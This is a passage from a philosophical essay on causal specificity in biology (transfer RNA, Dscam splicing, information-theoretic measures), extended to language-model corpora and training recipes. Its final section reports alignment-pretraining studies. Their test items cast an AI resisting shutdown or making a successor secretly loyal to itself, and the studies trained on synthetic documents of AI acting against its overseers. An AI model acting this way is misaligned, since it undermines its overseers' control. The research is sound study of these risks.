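Specificity gives Woodward a principled way to distinguish the causal role of genes from that of other factors. In a bacterium, DNA and polymerase are equally necessary for making RNA, but the DNA works like a dial and the polymerase more like a switch. Changing the DNA sequence changes the RNA sequence in a vast number of ways, while changing the amount of polymerase, as Stegmann notes, changes only how fast the cell makes RNA.

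Woodward's argument does not require genes to be stable causes of large-scale traits, and Woodward allowed that such relations may be uncommon. Woodward also did not hold that specific causes are always more important or more worth studying, and allowed that several causes might together give specific control over an outcome even if each gives little such control by itself.

Outside the making of RNA and proteins, specificity does not separate genes from other causes. *Causal selection in context* describes experiments in which the ecologists Nancy Schoeppner and Rick Relyea raised wood frog tadpoles under gradually increasing risk from predators, varying both the number of predators and the amount of prey the predators ate. The tadpoles' body measurements changed in correspondingly small steps. Predator density, an environmental cause, therefore acts as a dial for body size.

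The same paper gives Huntington's disease as the reverse case. A mutation in one gene causes it, and the paper treats both the mutation and the disease as either present or absent, so the gene works like a switch. But the mutation is a repeated stretch of DNA, and people with more repeats tend to develop symptoms earlier. The gene therefore looks more like a dial if the effect is the age at which symptoms begin, rather than whether someone gets the disease.

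How specific a cause is depends partly on how finely we measure the effect. If researchers record only whether a model flatters its users, the effect has only two states, so they cannot find a cause more specific than a switch. To find a cause that works like a dial, they would have to measure how much each model flatters.

A defender of parity as a rule of reasoning can accept all this, because INF applies to predators as readily as to DNA. Weber had already identified a middle position in 2006, on which causes differ in their degree of specificity, so they are not all on a par, but they don't fall into two fundamental kinds either. This leaves open whether DNA and RNA are at least the most specific causes of the sequence of proteins.

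### Weber's objection from transfer RNA

Weber argues that they do not rank highest on INF even there, because transfer RNA satisfies it equally well. Each kind of transfer RNA binds to particular codons and brings the amino acid they stand for. Together these molecules implement the genetic code, and biologists usually count them as part of the machinery, not as carriers of information.

If we hold the messenger RNA fixed and change which amino acid each transfer RNA carries, the cell will make a different protein. If we make the change only once, our control is limited, because a codon that appears twice in the message will still add the same amino acid both times. But if we swapped the transfer RNAs after each step, the same codon could add a different amino acid each time. We could then make any sequence from a message of the right length, even one that repeated a single base. INF requires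 only that the effect would follow if somebody intervened in this way, so transfer RNA is as specific a cause of protein sequence as messenger RNA.

One response is to add Waters's requirement of actual variation, since the genetic code hardly varies between organisms. That would rule out transfer RNA, but it would also bring back the problem of cells that make only one protein. Another response is to restore Lewis's restriction to small changes. We can get a new protein by altering a single messenger RNA molecule, whereas doing so through transfer RNA requires replacing many molecules over and over. Weber accepts this difference but asks why the size of a change should matter to an explanation.

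### Biologically normal interventions

Weber's remedy is to restrict which interventions count. When a student fails a test, it is true that the student would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher. It is also true that the student might have passed after an evening without drinking. Only the second possibility is worth thinking about. Weber takes this example from Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe and argues that biologists, too, consider only some of the ways in which things could have gone differently. They consider biologically normal interventions, which meet two conditions:

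- Natural processes, such as spontaneous mutation or an error in copying DNA, could also have produced the change.
- The organism or cell can survive the change.

Replacing one messenger RNA with another usually meets both conditions. Giving the cell a new set of transfer RNAs fails the survival condition, because it would alter all the cell's other proteins too. The cell could survive if we replaced only the transfer RNAs about to add amino acids to one protein and removed the replacements straight afterwards, but no natural process would do this. Weber concludes that DNA and messenger RNA are by far the most specific causes of protein sequence among those that normal interventions can change.

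This restriction partly assumes the privilege that it should explain. Weber's list of natural processes ends with an "etc." that covers "all known natural causes of genetic variation". This leaves out changes in temperature or in the number of predators, which are natural too. Dropping the word "genetic" would solve this problem, and DNA and RNA would still be the most specific causes of protein sequence. But predator density would then count as a normal and specific cause of a tadpole's size, so the result would not carry over from proteins to traits.

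Survival is also a problem, because many mutations in DNA are lethal. In a note, Weber still counts these as normal interventions by supposing that something else supplies the function the mutation destroyed. He makes no such allowance for transfer RNA. This looks like the inconsistency Oyama complained of, in which a theorist relaxes a standard for genes and enforces it for everything else. Weber replies that a cell with one lethal mutation is much closer to normal than a cell whose genetic code changes at every step. That seems right, but it makes normality a matter of degree.

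The restriction still has some basis outside our interests, because cells commonly survive a change in one message but rarely survive a change in the whole code. In 1968, Francis Crick gave much the same reason for why the code has stayed nearly the same across living things, arguing that any change would alter too many proteins at once. Weber also concedes that explanations of this sort are "infected by teleology", meaning that they depend on what the parts of an organism are for.

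Weber (2017), in *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity about Genetic Causes*, tries to do without normality. The new proposal, which adapts work by Maximilian Huber, ranks possibilities by how many changes they require and how difficult those changes are. If two mutations in the gene for a protein of 300 amino acids each change a different amino acid, there are 44,850 possible pairs of positions. Weber calculates that these mutations could produce more than 22 million proteins. This is too high, because changing one base can turn a codon into only nine others, which gives at most 44,850 × 9 × 9, or about 3.6 million. That is still a great many proteins for two ordinary mutations. Making the same proteins by changing transfer RNA would take at least four changes each, since somebody would have to restore the code after each substitution.

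This explains why small changes might matter after all, since an organism could undergo them more easily. But it requires a measure of how difficult a change is. In Huber's approach, the difficulty can depend on the number of steps, the energy required or whether a mechanism for the change exists. Weber assumes that this approach could be extended to transfer RNA but doesn't work out how. This hardly matters for the example above, because swapping transfer RNAs at every step would be difficult on any sensible measure. It would matter a good deal if the changes being compared were closer in difficulty.

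### Baxter and the engineered code

Baxter also uses the engineered transfer RNA from Schultz's laboratory to argue against Weber, because biologists care about what it does even though it is artificial. Earlier researchers had made living cells use an artificial amino acid in place of a natural one, which changed every protein that contained the natural one and could poison the cell. Schultz's group instead used a stop codon, which normally marks the end of a protein. They engineered a transfer RNA that inserts an artificial amino acid at the stop codon, and an enzyme that attaches the amino acid to the transfer RNA. Researchers could then put that codon at a chosen point in a gene, and the cell would add the artificial amino acid at the matching point in the protein while using the ordinary code elsewhere.

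There are now many such transfer RNAs, each carrying a different artificial amino acid. The transfer RNA, rather than the gene, explains why a protein contains one artificial amino acid and not another, because the stop codon is the same in both cases. Baxter concludes that which kinds of specificity are relevant depends on the research programme and the techniques available at the time.

This is a good objection to Weber's condition about natural processes, but it does not put transfer RNA on a par with messenger RNA in every respect. The engineered molecules determine which artificial amino acid is added, while the gene still determines where it goes and the rest of the protein. Nobody has built the cell in Weber's thought experiment, in which the code changes at every step. Baxter also keeps a version of the survival condition, since a new protein that falls apart immediately or harms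 the cell is of little use to most biologists.

### Why weights are trivially specific

A language model's weights are in much the same position as transfer RNA. Suppose someone could set all of a finished model's weights by hand and knew which numbers to enter. They could give the model any political slant, tone or favourite word the network was capable of having, to any degree it could show. Each set of weights would reliably produce one degree of the trait.

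One part of INF seems to count against the weights, because an enormous number of different settings would give a model the same tone. We could avoid this by treating all the settings that give the same tone as a single state of the cause, but then the states of the cause would match the effect by definition. The weights would pass in this way for any trait, so passing doesn't show where a particular trait came from. The finished weights are also not an alternative to the corpus and the recipe, because the corpus and the recipe act through them.

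Inherited weights are a more serious candidate, because the developer trains the model further. Yet someone with unlimited freedom could probably choose starting weights that led to almost any trait under a given recipe. They could start from a model that already had the trait and already earned high rewards, so that training changed it little. But the same freedom would make the other causes specific too. Someone who could write trillions of words of pretraining text to order could probably produce any tone that way, and so could someone who was free to score every response as they pleased. If we allow every conceivable intervention, the corpus, the recipe and the inherited weights all look highly specific, and the parity thesis holds trivially.

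### What counts as normal for a developer

Weber's two conditions have fairly natural counterparts here. A normal intervention would be one that a developer can carry out with existing methods and that leaves a working language model. Developers can change the data by filtering the corpus, altering its mixture or rewriting the instruction examples. They can also change the reward signals and the training settings, or start from a different checkpoint (a saved set of weights). Setting billions of weights by hand is not normal in this sense, because random numbers would produce gibberish and nobody knows how to work out the right ones.

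This restriction matters most for inherited weights. In principle they have a vast number of possible states, but a developer with six suitable checkpoints has a dial with only six positions. The developer has much finer control over the mixture of instruction data, which can contain, for example, any proportion of formal replies.

That still does not make the recipe the specific cause of every trait. Suppose that a developer scores the formality of a model's replies from 0 to 10. The developer trains models from two checkpoints, A and B, and varies only the share of formal replies in the instruction data. The scores here are invented:

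| Share of formal replies | Score starting from A | Score starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 5 |
| 25% | 3 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 75% | 7 | 5 |
| 100% | 9 | 5 |

The instruction data work like a perfect dial when the developer starts from A but have no effect when the developer starts from B, just as turning a radio's dial has no effect when the power is off. The recipe's control is therefore specific but not stable. The choice between A and B has only two states, yet it determines whether the recipe has any control. A developer who had tried only one of them would conclude either that the recipe determines formality (from A) or that it is irrelevant (from B).

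Restricting ourselves to normal interventions also has a drawback. If we rank changes by cost, as in Weber's later proposal, the recipe will tend to look more specific than the corpus because it is cheaper to vary. A developer's budget limits which corpora it can try, whereas a cell's survival doesn't depend on anyone's budget. We can reduce this problem by considering all the corpora a developer could use, including those nobody has paid to train on, but then we usually have to estimate their effects instead of observing them.

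Baxter's point about technology applies even more strongly to models than to cells. Researchers can already edit some weights to change a particular fact that a model gives, and they can average the weights of related models to combine their abilities. These methods are far from setting a whole personality by hand. But if they improve, changing the weights will become a normal intervention, and inherited weights will become a finer dial even if training works the same way.

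What is normal also depends on who is intervening. A company that pretrains its own models can change the corpus, the recipe and the checkpoint. A small group that downloads an open model can change the recipe and choose among the available checkpoints, but it can't change the corpus each was trained on. Someone who plants misleading text on the web may be able to change a little of the corpus and nothing else. All three could apply INF correctly to the same model and still disagree about which cause gives the most control over it.

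## Splicing of the Dscam gene: the Griffiths–Stotz response

Waters conceded that in animals, plants and fungi DNA shares the role of actual difference-maker with the molecules that control splicing, but held that DNA is the most specific of these causes. Griffiths and Stotz deny that DNA is always the most specific. Their most striking example is Dscam, a fruit-fly gene from which the fly's cells can make 38,016 different proteins without any change to the DNA.

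### One gene, 38,016 proteins

A cell first copies a gene into RNA made up of exons and introns. It cuts out the introns to make messenger RNA, and in alternative splicing it also leaves out some of the exons. Griffiths and Stotz (2013), in *Genetics and Philosophy*, give the example of a gene with four exons whose messenger RNAs each contain three of them. The cell can make four messenger RNAs from this gene: 123, 124, 134 and 234.

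A large complex of RNA and protein called the spliceosome does the cutting and joining. The sequences that mark the ends of an intron are short and often too weak to determine where the spliceosome cuts. Other proteins bind to the RNA nearby and make the spliceosome more or less likely to use a particular site. There are around two hundred of these proteins, and their relative amounts in a cell strongly influence which messages the cell makes. Signals from outside the cell can change those amounts or activate some of the proteins.

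In Dscam, 20 exons appear in every message. Armitage, Sun and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative Profiling of Drosophila melanogaster Dscam1 Isoforms Reveals No Changes in Splicing*, describe another 95 that come in four groups, of 12, 48, 33 and 2. (Biologists now call the gene Dscam1.) Each message contains exactly one exon from each group, so the number of possible messages is

12 × 48 × 33 × 2 = 38,016

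The resulting proteins sit on the surface of neurons, and each version binds mainly to copies of itself. According to Dong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The modern expansion of Dscam1 isoform diversity in Drosophila*, a neuron makes only 10 to 50 of the versions, which it makes at random. Neighbouring neurons therefore tend to have different sets. When two branches of the same neuron touch, their matching proteins bind and the branches move apart, which spreads them over different territory. Rare mutations aside, every neuron in a fly has the same Dscam gene, so the gene cannot explain why their Dscam proteins differ.

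### Distributed specificity

Griffiths and Stotz call their general view distributed specificity. Stotz (2006), in *Molecular Epigenesis*, set it out as a criticism of how people had read Francis Crick. In 1958 Crick had defined information as "the precise determination of sequence" in a nucleic acid or a protein. Stotz accepts this definition, and also Crick's claim that such information never passes from a protein back into DNA. Stotz rejects the further assumption that all of it comes from the stretch of DNA that the cell copies. Other factors help to determine the sequence in three ways:

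- **Activation.** A liver cell and a neuron have the same DNA but copy different genes, because different proteins and signals have switched those genes on.
- **Selection.** Splicing factors affect which exons end up in the message.
- **Creation.** Some processes produce sequences that the DNA does not contain. Enzymes can change single bases in the RNA, and a cell can join exons from separate RNA copies, so that a gene with exons 1234 yields 231 or 233.

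On this view, DNA, regulatory molecules, environmental signals and the cell's history together specify the sequence of a finished RNA or protein. Stotz wrote that the regulatory factors are "on a par with coding information", since they help specify the same sequence.

Creation is the hardest of the three for Waters to accommodate. Selection is easier because, as Griffiths and Stotz accept, it leaves the bases within each exon in the order they had in the DNA. Waters could therefore say that sequence specificity concerns only this order. Griffiths and Stotz reply that sequence specificity would then no longer cover where a sequence begins and ends or what it contains. Crick wanted to explain how cells make products that do particular jobs, and a protein made without one of the exons may do a different job.

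They also object to how Waters limited the claim about DNA. One limit was to consider only the RNA a cell first copies from a gene, before any splicing. By definition, splicing has not yet altered that RNA, so the result is close to trivial. Cells also do most of their splicing while still copying the gene, so a complete unspliced copy may never exist. Waters further suggested that each splice variant could technically count as the product of a different "split gene". Dscam would then be 38,016 genes, and variation in splicing would become variation in genes by definition.

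A better objection is that other genes code for the splicing factors, so the whole genome might still determine every sequence even if no single gene does. Griffiths and Stotz answer that signals from outside the cell activate many of these factors. A simpler answer is that two neurons in the same fly share the whole genome, so differences in DNA cannot explain why their Dscam proteins differ.

Dscam is a weaker example of the environment's contribution. Armitage and colleagues infected flies and cultured fly cells with *E. coli*. The immune system responded, but Dscam splicing did not detectably change. Earlier studies of mosquitoes, shrimp and crayfish had found some changes after infection, so the environment may matter more in those animals. In the fly, most of the variety seems to come from chance.

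### Specificity in bits

To claim that one cause is more specific than another, we need a way to compare them. In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015) proposed using mutual information, which is how many bits of uncertainty about the effect we remove by setting the cause to a known value.

The uncertainty about an effect E is its entropy:

H(E) = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e)

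Here p(e) is the probability of each possible outcome. If there are n equally likely outcomes, the entropy is simply log₂ n, so four outcomes give 2 bits and eight give 3. The specificity of a cause C for E is then

I(E; do(C)) = H(E) − H(E | do(C))

The last term is the average uncertainty that remains after an intervention on C. Reading a barometer reduces our uncertainty about tomorrow's weather, but moving its needle by hand doesn't, so the needle has no causal specificity for the weather.

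This measure combines the two sides of Woodward's condition INF in one number. A cause scores highly only if it has many states and they reliably lead to different outcomes, so an on–off switch can never score more than 1 bit.

Consider a cell in which four DNA sequences are equally likely and the copying enzyme, polymerase, is present half the time, whatever the sequence. Without polymerase there is no RNA. The probability of no RNA is therefore one half, and the probability of each of the four RNA sequences is one eighth:

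H(E) = ½ × 1 + 4 × (⅛ × 3) = 2 bits

If we set the DNA, we still don't know whether there will be any RNA, so the DNA removes 1 bit of uncertainty and leaves 1 bit. If we set the polymerase to "absent", no uncertainty remains. If we set it to "present", four sequences are equally likely, which leaves 2 bits. The average is 1 bit, so the polymerase also removes 1 bit. The two causes are equally specific, even though the DNA works like a dial and the polymerase like a switch.

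Suppose that polymerase is always present. The uncertainty about the RNA is still 2 bits, but setting the DNA removes all of it and setting the polymerase to "present" removes none. The DNA therefore scores 2 bits and the polymerase 0, where each scored 1 before, although both work exactly as they did. If polymerase were present only a quarter of the time, the DNA would score 0.5 bits and the polymerase about 0.8, so the polymerase, a switch, would be more specific than the DNA, a dial.

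Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues conclude that the specificity of a cause is not well defined until we assign probabilities to its states. The polymerase example shows that the probabilities of the other causes matter as well. But having more states still helps a cause score higher. With 1,024 equally likely sequences and polymerase present half the time, the DNA would score 5 bits and the polymerase would still score 1 bit.

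### Which probabilities to use

The three main positions in the dispute correspond to three settings of the measure.

- **Actual variation** uses the frequency of each state in some real population. This is Waters's idea of actual difference-making in numerical form.
- **All possible variation** includes every state that the cause could take, usually with equal probabilities. This corresponds to INF.
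- **Biologically normal variation** includes only the states that Weber's normal interventions could produce.

In a bacterium that always has polymerase, the presence of the enzyme scores 0 bits when only actual variation is counted, but more than 0 when all possible variation is counted, because somebody could remove the enzyme. Waters and Woodward could therefore report different numbers for the same enzyme without disagreeing about how it works.

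### Dividing the bits between DNA and splicing

When DNA (D) and splicing (S) together determine a messenger RNA, the chain rule of information theory divides the total between them:

I(E; D, S) = I(E; D) + I(E; S | D)

All of these terms refer to interventions. The first term on the right is what we learn about the message from knowing which gene the cell copied. The second is what we also learn from knowing how the cell spliced it, given the gene. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues compared three cases on actual variation, treating the alternatives in each as equally common:

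| Messenger RNAs compared | Genes | Splice variants per gene | DNA | Splicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dscam in a fly's brain | 1 | 38,016 | 0 bits | 15.2 bits |
| The related human genes | 2 | 3 | 1 bit | 1.6 bits |
| Vertebrate cell-adhesion genes | about 100 | about 150 | 6.6 bits | 7.2 bits |

The fly's brain has only one Dscam DNA sequence, which gives log₂ 1, or 0 bits, while the 38,016 possible splice variants give log₂ 38,016, or about 15.2 bits. The 100 cell-adhesion genes could produce about 15,000 messages altogether, which gives 13.9 bits. The choice of gene accounts for 6.6 of these and splicing for the rest.

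Weber (2017) points out in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* that actual splice variants are very unlikely to be equally common. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues assumed they were, mainly because nobody had good data on the real frequencies. This assumption can change whether splicing or DNA ranks as the more specific cause. Griffiths and Stotz themselves cite a large survey of the human genome which found that one variant of a gene usually dominates in a given condition. Suppose one variant of each human Dscam gene made up 90 per cent of its messages and the other two 5 per cent each. Splicing would then score about 0.57 bits, not 1.6. If the cell used both genes equally, DNA would score 1 bit and be the more specific cause.

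The fly result is much safer, because any variation in splicing beats a score of 0. Armitage and colleagues also mention sequencing that had detected 18,496 of the 19,008 possible versions of the part of the protein outside the cell. The few missing variants hardly affect the total, since losing half of all the variants would lower it by only 1 bit.

### From the messenger RNA to the neuron

Those 15.2 bits concern the sequence of a messenger RNA, and the score could be very different for a trait of the neuron. In *A systematic CRISPR screen reveals redundant and specific roles for Dscam1*, researchers deleted exons from the gene, leaving flies with between 396 and 18,612 possible versions of the outer part of the protein. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, could still tell their own neuron from others as long as about 2,000 versions remained, no matter which ones.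 Neighbouring neurons need to differ, but swapping one version for another usually wouldn't change how the dendrites behave.

Which versions were present mattered more for axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from the neuron. Some axons grew abnormally when particular exons or groups of exons were missing. Splicing may therefore be a fairly specific cause of how an axon grows, but hardly a specific cause of how dendrites avoid each other. Like DNA, splicing can have a special role in making proteins without having one in the development of the organism.

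These experiments also made the Dscam DNA an actual difference-maker, because the flies no longer all had the same gene. Dong and colleagues found that flies with fewer possible versions of the protein generally laid fewer eggs and died sooner, though the size of the effect depended on which group of exons the researchers had cut.

DNA also varies between species. Across 178 species of insects and crustaceans, Dong and colleagues found that the number of possible outer parts of the Dscam protein ranged from 2,106 in the human louse to 74,646 in a prawn. If the variants are equally common, splicing can supply about 11 bits in the louse and 16 in the prawn. The maximum specificity of splicing therefore depends on the DNA, because a cell can only select among alternative exons that its DNA contains.

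### Weber's reply

Weber had argued that DNA and messenger RNA are more specific than splicing if we consider only biologically normal interventions. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues objected that this compared the splicing that cells actually do with practically unlimited mutation of the DNA. Splicing machinery also evolves, so if we count the variations that could evolve in DNA, we should count those that could evolve in splicing too. This argument applies the parity rule, and Weber accepts that the same standard must apply to both.

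The reply first rejects two of the settings, actual variation and all possible variation, which leaves normal variation. Scores for actual variation depend so heavily on how common each state is in a particular population that they are hard to compare across contexts. All possible variation includes absurd cases, such as a spliceosome that recognizes a different sequence after every cut. Such a spliceosome could make far more messages than any real one, but no natural process would produce it.

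Weber then argues that splicing has no normal variation beyond the known variants. The spliceosome recognises short signals that recur along the RNA. It could evolve to recognise different signals, but the existing RNA would almost certainly not contain a second complete set in the right places, so splicing would stop. A mutation that added new exons would change the RNA itself, so it would count as variation in the DNA.

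This is convincing for a wholesale change in the spliceosome, but less so for the two hundred or so other proteins that influence where the spliceosome cuts. A change in one of them could presumably lead a cell to skip an exon it normally keeps, using signals already there. Some of the resulting proteins might work well enough for the cell to survive. So splicing probably has at least a little spare variation, though nobody in this dispute has estimated how much.

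For DNA, Weber considers a coding sequence of 999 bases, which is about average. It specifies 333 amino acids, and with 20 possibilities for each there are 20³³³ possible proteins. That is about 1,439 bits (Weber's figure of 1,441.6 is slightly off). Nearly all of these proteins will never exist, so Weber also does the calculation for changes to just two of the amino acids:

log₂(333 × 332 / 2 × 20²) ≈ 24.4 bits

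This is well above the 15.2 bits for splicing in fly Dscam. With the limit of nine new codons per changed base, two mutations give at most 22.1 bits, which is still more than splicing.

However, this result depends on allowing two mutations. A mutation to one base of this gene could produce at most 333 × 9 = 2,997 altered proteins, or 11.5 bits, which is less than splicing. Dscam itself is longer, at about 6,000 bases, but one such mutation would still give at most 14.1 bits, so splicing would remain the more specific cause. Two mutations would give up to 27.3 bits, which would make DNA more specific.

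Weber defends allowing two mutations because both could easily occur within a few generations, and adds that insertions, deletions and other kinds of mutation would raise the total further. They would, but many of them would also ruin the protein, and a normal intervention is supposed to leave the organism working. The definition of a normal intervention doesn't specify how many mutations to allow or how many generations to wait. These figures therefore support the earlier argument by Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues that Weber's criterion needed to take timescale into account.

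Weber also treats every pair of mutations as equally likely, just after criticising the same assumption about splice variants. If we used real frequencies, and only one gene copy in a million had a new pair of mutations, DNA would score less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Weber can reply that frequencies are irrelevant, because a state counts as long as its probability isn't negligible. That position is consistent, but the score is then just a count of the alternatives we have decided to include, expressed in bits.

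The two sides are partly answering different questions. Splicing explains why two neurons in the same fly have different Dscam proteins, and mutations are almost irrelevant to that difference. But mutation is the better answer to the question of what could easily have given a fly's descendants a protein that no fly has now.

### Specific products and specific causes

*Causal selection in context* argues that Griffiths and Stotz changed the subject. Waters and Woodward treat specificity as a property of the relation between one cause and one effect, whereas Griffiths and Stotz treat it as a feature of the product, its exact sequence. Biologists then have to explain how the cell achieves that specificity. Many factors can jointly determine an exact sequence even if none of them is specific in Woodward's sense. The paper therefore criticises Griffiths and Stotz for describing all these factors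 as causally specific difference-makers. According to the paper, they showed instead that gene products typically have no highly specific cause.

The first part of this criticism is right. Sixteen on–off switches have 65,536 possible settings, enough to select any one of 38,016 variants, yet no single switch can supply more than 1 bit. But a similar limit applies to DNA, since each position in a sequence holds one of four bases and can supply at most 2 bits. Weber calculates 1,439 bits for DNA by treating the whole sequence as one variable. If we also treat a cell's splicing factors as one variable, as the 2015 measure does, splicing can also be a highly specific cause. It would be unfair to combine the bases but count the splicing factors one by one.

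There may be a good reason to treat the bases of a gene differently from splicing factors. The bases belong to one molecule and a cell copies them together, whereas splicing factors are separate molecules whose amounts can change independently. But someone would have to explain why this difference affects how specific a cause is, and not just how easy it is to study.

*Causal selection in context* also draws a lesson for philosophers from its claim that scientists' aims and the causes they select are interdependent. The philosopher Helen Longino found that researchers on human behaviour mostly build on work that uses their own approach. Philosophers who study successful explanations to learn what makes a good cause therefore have a biased sample.

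Measuring specificity in bits does not remove this bias, because someone still has to choose the effect, the population and the probabilities. Messenger RNA is a convenient effect to choose because biologists can sequence it and count the variants, whereas the shape of a neuron is much harder to sort into a list of possible states. Once those choices are made, though, the answer no longer depends on anyone's interests. For example, the Dscam gene does not vary between the neurons of a normal fly, even if a biologist prefers genetic explanations.

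### Parity or differences of degree

The 2015 measure fits well with parity as a rule of reasoning, because anyone can apply the measure to any cause. In that sense, Griffiths and Stotz's response defends parity. It also refutes the claim that DNA is always the most specific actual difference-maker.

The Griffiths–Stotz response does not support the stronger thesis that causes do not differ in their roles. The difference between 15.2 bits and 0 is large, and in Waters's bacterium the advantage is reversed. Stotz's phrase "on a par" is therefore misleading if it suggests equal contributions. The closest scores, 7.2 and 6.6 bits for the cell-adhesion genes, depend on the doubtful assumption that all the variants are equally common. The causes differ in degree, and biologists have to measure these differences separately for each effect and population. This is compatible with Griffiths and Gray's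 original claim that nothing divides developmental resources into two fundamental kinds, because neither DNA nor splicing always scores higher.

There may still be differences in kind between causes that mutual information cannot capture, because it depends only on how outcomes vary with a cause's settings, not on how the cause produces them. Someone who picks one book from a library of 38,016 supplies 15.2 bits, but need not have written it. Similarly, splicing selects among exons, while the DNA determines what each exon contains. A defender of genes could fairly say that writing and choosing are different roles. However, this distinction doesn't separate DNA from everything else, since RNA editing also writes new sequence.

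### Corpus and recipe in bits

The measure helps with a problem left over from the invented models that flatter their users. Of the three models trained on corpus C1 or C2 with recipe R1 or R2, only C1–R2 flattered. Nobody had trained C2–R1, and Waters's definition gave the same verdict however that missing model would behave. If we treat the four combinations as equally likely, the scores for flattery differ:

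| Cause that we set | If C2–R1 would not flatter | If C2–R1 would flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus alone | 0.31 bits | 0 bits |
| Recipe alone | 0.31 bits | 0 bits |
| Corpus and recipe together | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |

In the right-hand column, half the models with any given corpus flatter, as do half the models with any given recipe. Setting only one of the two therefore gives us no information about whether a model flatters, though setting both determines it. By the chain rule, the whole bit goes to whichever cause we count second. This is the purest form of distributed specificity, because there is no fact about how much of the control belongs to each cause. In the left-hand column, each cause has 0.31 bits by itself, and the remaining 0.19 bits appear only when we set both.

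With real models, the scores would also depend on how many versions a researcher could afford to train. If someone compares two corpora and fifty recipes, the corpus can score at most 1 bit, while the recipe can score up to 5.6. Testing equal numbers of each would remove that advantage, but the versions also need to be comparably varied. If ten recipes differ only in a minor setting, they might all produce the same trait. The recipe would then score 0, even if a more unusual one would have changed the trait completely. Biologists can ask which variants occur in nature. The nearest equivalent for corpora and recipes is the range that developers use, and they publish little of it.

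## Models that differ only in their pretraining corpus

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models on different corpora to test whether models make worse choices because their corpora contain so much writing about AI behaving badly, from science fiction to technical papers on AI safety.

### Well-behaved and badly behaved AI in the corpus

Each of their main models has 6.9 billion weights. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining, a shorter stage that completes the base model, used another 50 billion tokens of longer and better text. The models shared a network design and later went through the same post-training, but their corpora differed:

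- The unfiltered corpus was web text with whatever it happened to contain about AI.
- For the filtered corpus, a program removed documents that matched a blocklist of terms connected with AI, about 9 per cent of the total, and repeated other documents to make up the length.
- The misalignment corpus was the unfiltered one plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, written by other language models, in which an AI acts against the people it is supposed to serve.
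- The alignment corpus was the unfiltered one plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents in which an AI in a similar position acts as it should.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The misaligned action would help an AI achieve many of the goals it might have, for example by keeping it from being shut down. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must choose between following the developers' specification and making the successor secretly loyal to the present model. The researchers had generated synthetic documents about similar situations for the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, but not for the 1,503 based on textbooks.

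The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. Every prompt told the model it was an AI.

| Corpus | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 41 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Misalignment | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Alignment | 9 | 6 | 12 |

Among the four base models, the corpus is the actual difference-maker for these choices, provided that nothing else relevant differed. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that adding documents also reshuffled the order of the others, and that they could afford only one run per corpus. Their error margins therefore reflect variation across eight question formats rather than across training runs. Chance is a poor explanation for the fall from 45 to 9 per cent, especially as the textbook questions show a similar fall.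 It could explain the rise from 45 to 51 per cent, which the textbook questions don't show.

It is less clear which feature of the corpus mattered. The researchers also added old novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI. These had much less effect than the synthetic documents, which were far closer to the test, with about 2,800 of each type for an average article question. "More positive writing about AI" therefore describes the cause too broadly. A more proportionate description is "text in which AI systems choose well in situations like those in the test".

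The added documents hardly changed the models' scores on the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion. The corpus therefore came fairly close to having only one effect, which is one sense of causal specificity, though the models trained on the alignment corpus also scored 2 to 4 points lower on tests of general ability.

### What post-training did to the differences

Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses to the same prompt. Post-training narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 42 points to 29. Telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered the scores further, to 34 per cent for the unfiltered corpus and 9 per cent for the alignment corpus.

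The base model trained on the misalignment corpus chose the misaligned action 6 percentage points more often than the unfiltered base model. After post-training, it chose that action only 27 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for the unfiltered model. We therefore can't say whether this corpus makes a model more or less misaligned without also specifying the post-training recipe.

The comparison also used a fairly weak recipe. The recipe included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly concerned users making harmful requests, whereas the test concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI. If the recipe had targeted the same choices as the test, the corpus might have mattered much less.

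The corpus's effect was also unstable under some kinds of further training. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all four became broadly misaligned, and no corpus consistently protected against this. Further training on harmless material, such as programming exercises, left the differences between the models largely intact.

### The same text, earlier or later

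The researchers also tried adding the synthetic documents only near the end, using about 500 million tokens of them instead of 5.5 billion. The effects on the base models were larger. The base model chose the misaligned action 67 per cent of the time when the misalignment documents appeared only in midtraining, and about 74 per cent when they appeared only in a short extra stage after it. After post-training, both models still chose it about 47 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the unfiltered model and 27 per cent for a model with the same type of document spread throughout its corpus.

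Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested timing more strictly. They had a separate model write short first-person comments on about 10 per cent of the documents in a corpus, judging each document by a written set of values. One model was trained on a version of the corpus with these comments throughout, and another on a version with them only in midtraining. Both models were trained to predict exactly the same tokens and had the same post-training.

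On moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, the model with comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the other model. Both had 3 billion weights. In a smaller pair, with 1.7 billion weights and a fifth as much training text, the gap was only about 4 points. Against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, comments in midtraining alone worked at least as well as comments throughout.

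So text added late was enough to change the choices Tice and colleagues measured, but not those in the dilemmas Minder and colleagues used. The two results may be compatible, because both the tests and the added text differed. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found no single best time to start these interventions. Starting after 20 to 60 per cent of pretraining often made models most robust, while starting at the beginning made it easier to steer them towards safe answers.

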